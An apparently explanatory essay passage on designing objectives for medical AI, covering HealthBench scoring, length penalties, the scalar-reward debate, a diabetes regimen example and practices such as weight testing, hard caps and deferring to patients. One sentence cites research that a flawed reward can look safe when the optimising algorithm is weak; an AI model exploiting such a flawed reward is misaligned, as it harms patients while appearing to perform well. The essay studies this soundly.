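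Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). They may write shorter answers that meet fewer positive criteria. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, expert reference answers average 94 words, while models typically produce 200 to 500.

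Length is a crude measure of burden. *MDIA* (2026) warns that its length penalty may discourage useful warnings about a patient's other conditions, and proposes asking clinicians how length relates to quality. But clinicians may disagree. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), specialists in spinal conditions valued longer advice as defensive coverage, while obesity specialists found some recommendations too aggressive. A single penalty for length or extra tests would suit only one of these groups.

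### Whether one number is enough

Oralytics, the insulin system and HealthBench all end up with a single score. Computer scientists disagree about whether a single score can always express what an agent should pursue. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that a scalar reward, a single number at each step, can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

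Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that agents need rewards with several components. They argued that a single-number reward cannot account for some aspects of intelligence and, even where it can, creates an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

A single score can fail when there is a limit on average harm. Suppose a clinic wants the largest reduction in HbA1c with an average of no more than four episodes of low glucose per patient a year. Regimen X lowers HbA1c by 2 points with six episodes, regimen Y by 1.5 points with four, and regimen Z by 1 point with none. If everyone must have the same regimen, the clinic chooses Y because X breaks the limit.

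Now suppose that half of the patients must have Z and the clinic chooses X or Y for the rest. With X, patients average three episodes and a reduction of 1.5 points. With Y, they average two episodes and a reduction of 1.25 points. Both options meet the limit, so the clinic now chooses X. If each regimen had a fixed score and the clinic maximised the average, it would choose the higher-scoring of X and Y in both situations, so no set of scores can produce both choices.

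*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet for a scalar reward to represent them. One is that mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order. The clinic's limit violates this condition. Another is that the decision-maker can rank every pair of options, but the partial order for chemotherapy results leaves some pairs unranked.

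A scalar reward can still work if people have settled on fixed weights and have no such limits. This is difficult in medicine because people disagree about the weights and change their minds. Designers can combine the aims into one number for the algorithm while recording each aim separately, so that a team can see which aim has suffered and change its weight. Oralytics allows this because brushing quality and messages are separate quantities.

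### Practices for setting objectives

Designers should list the aims before they discuss how to weight them, and ask patients what is missing. Neglected aims can suffer, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment conciseness fell sharply when the criteria barely rewarded it. The idea that asking patients first leads to a better list, and then to better care, is an inference.

Exchange rates are easier to check in natural units. An Oralytics user may have no opinion on a penalty of 100, but can say whether avoiding one extra message is worth 100 seconds of good brushing. The only evidence that this changes people's answers is one remark by a lung committee member, so this practice also rests on inference, although the arithmetic behind it is certain.

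There is more support for testing a range of weights. In real data, this has shown that some results change with the weights, including the choice of schizophrenia treatment and the ranking of models on HealthBench. Trella and colleagues used the same approach in simulation and found that the best penalty depended on their assumptions. These tests show which weights matter, but they have not shown that patients do better when designers run them. For software that acts alone, designers should also repeat the test with stronger algorithms, because Pan and colleagues found that a flawed reward can appear safe when the algorithm is weak.

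Some limits should stay outside the reward function. The largest Oralytics penalty works almost like a ban because it is 200 points and brushing quality cannot exceed 180. If the team later measured quality on a scale of 1,000, the same penalty would no longer prevent a message. A separate cap on the number of messages would still work.

A randomised trial of 247 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2013, tested a limit of this kind in insulin pumps. The pumps stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell below a set level. This reduced night-time exposure to low glucose by more than a third without raising HbA1c. The result supports that particular limit, but extending it to other systems is an inference.

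Finally, software should defer to a person when its advice changes within the range of weights that people reasonably hold. For drugs X and Y, the advice switches to Y when the weight on avoiding weight gain reaches one-third. If patients like this one have weights between 0.4 and 0.7, the software can recommend Y without knowing the exact figure. If the range is 0.2 to 0.6, it should ask the patient. Weights inferred from past prescriptions can be so unstable that the range covers almost the whole scale, in which case the software would have to ask nearly everyone.

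The case for deferring in this way is inferred from the evidence on disagreement, and the closest test involved people choosing links on a website. Deferring also adds to patient burden, because questions take time and a referral may mean another visit. Designers therefore also need to decide how much burden to accept in return for the benefits of deferral, such as how many extra consultations are worth accepting to prevent one treatment that a patient would have refused.
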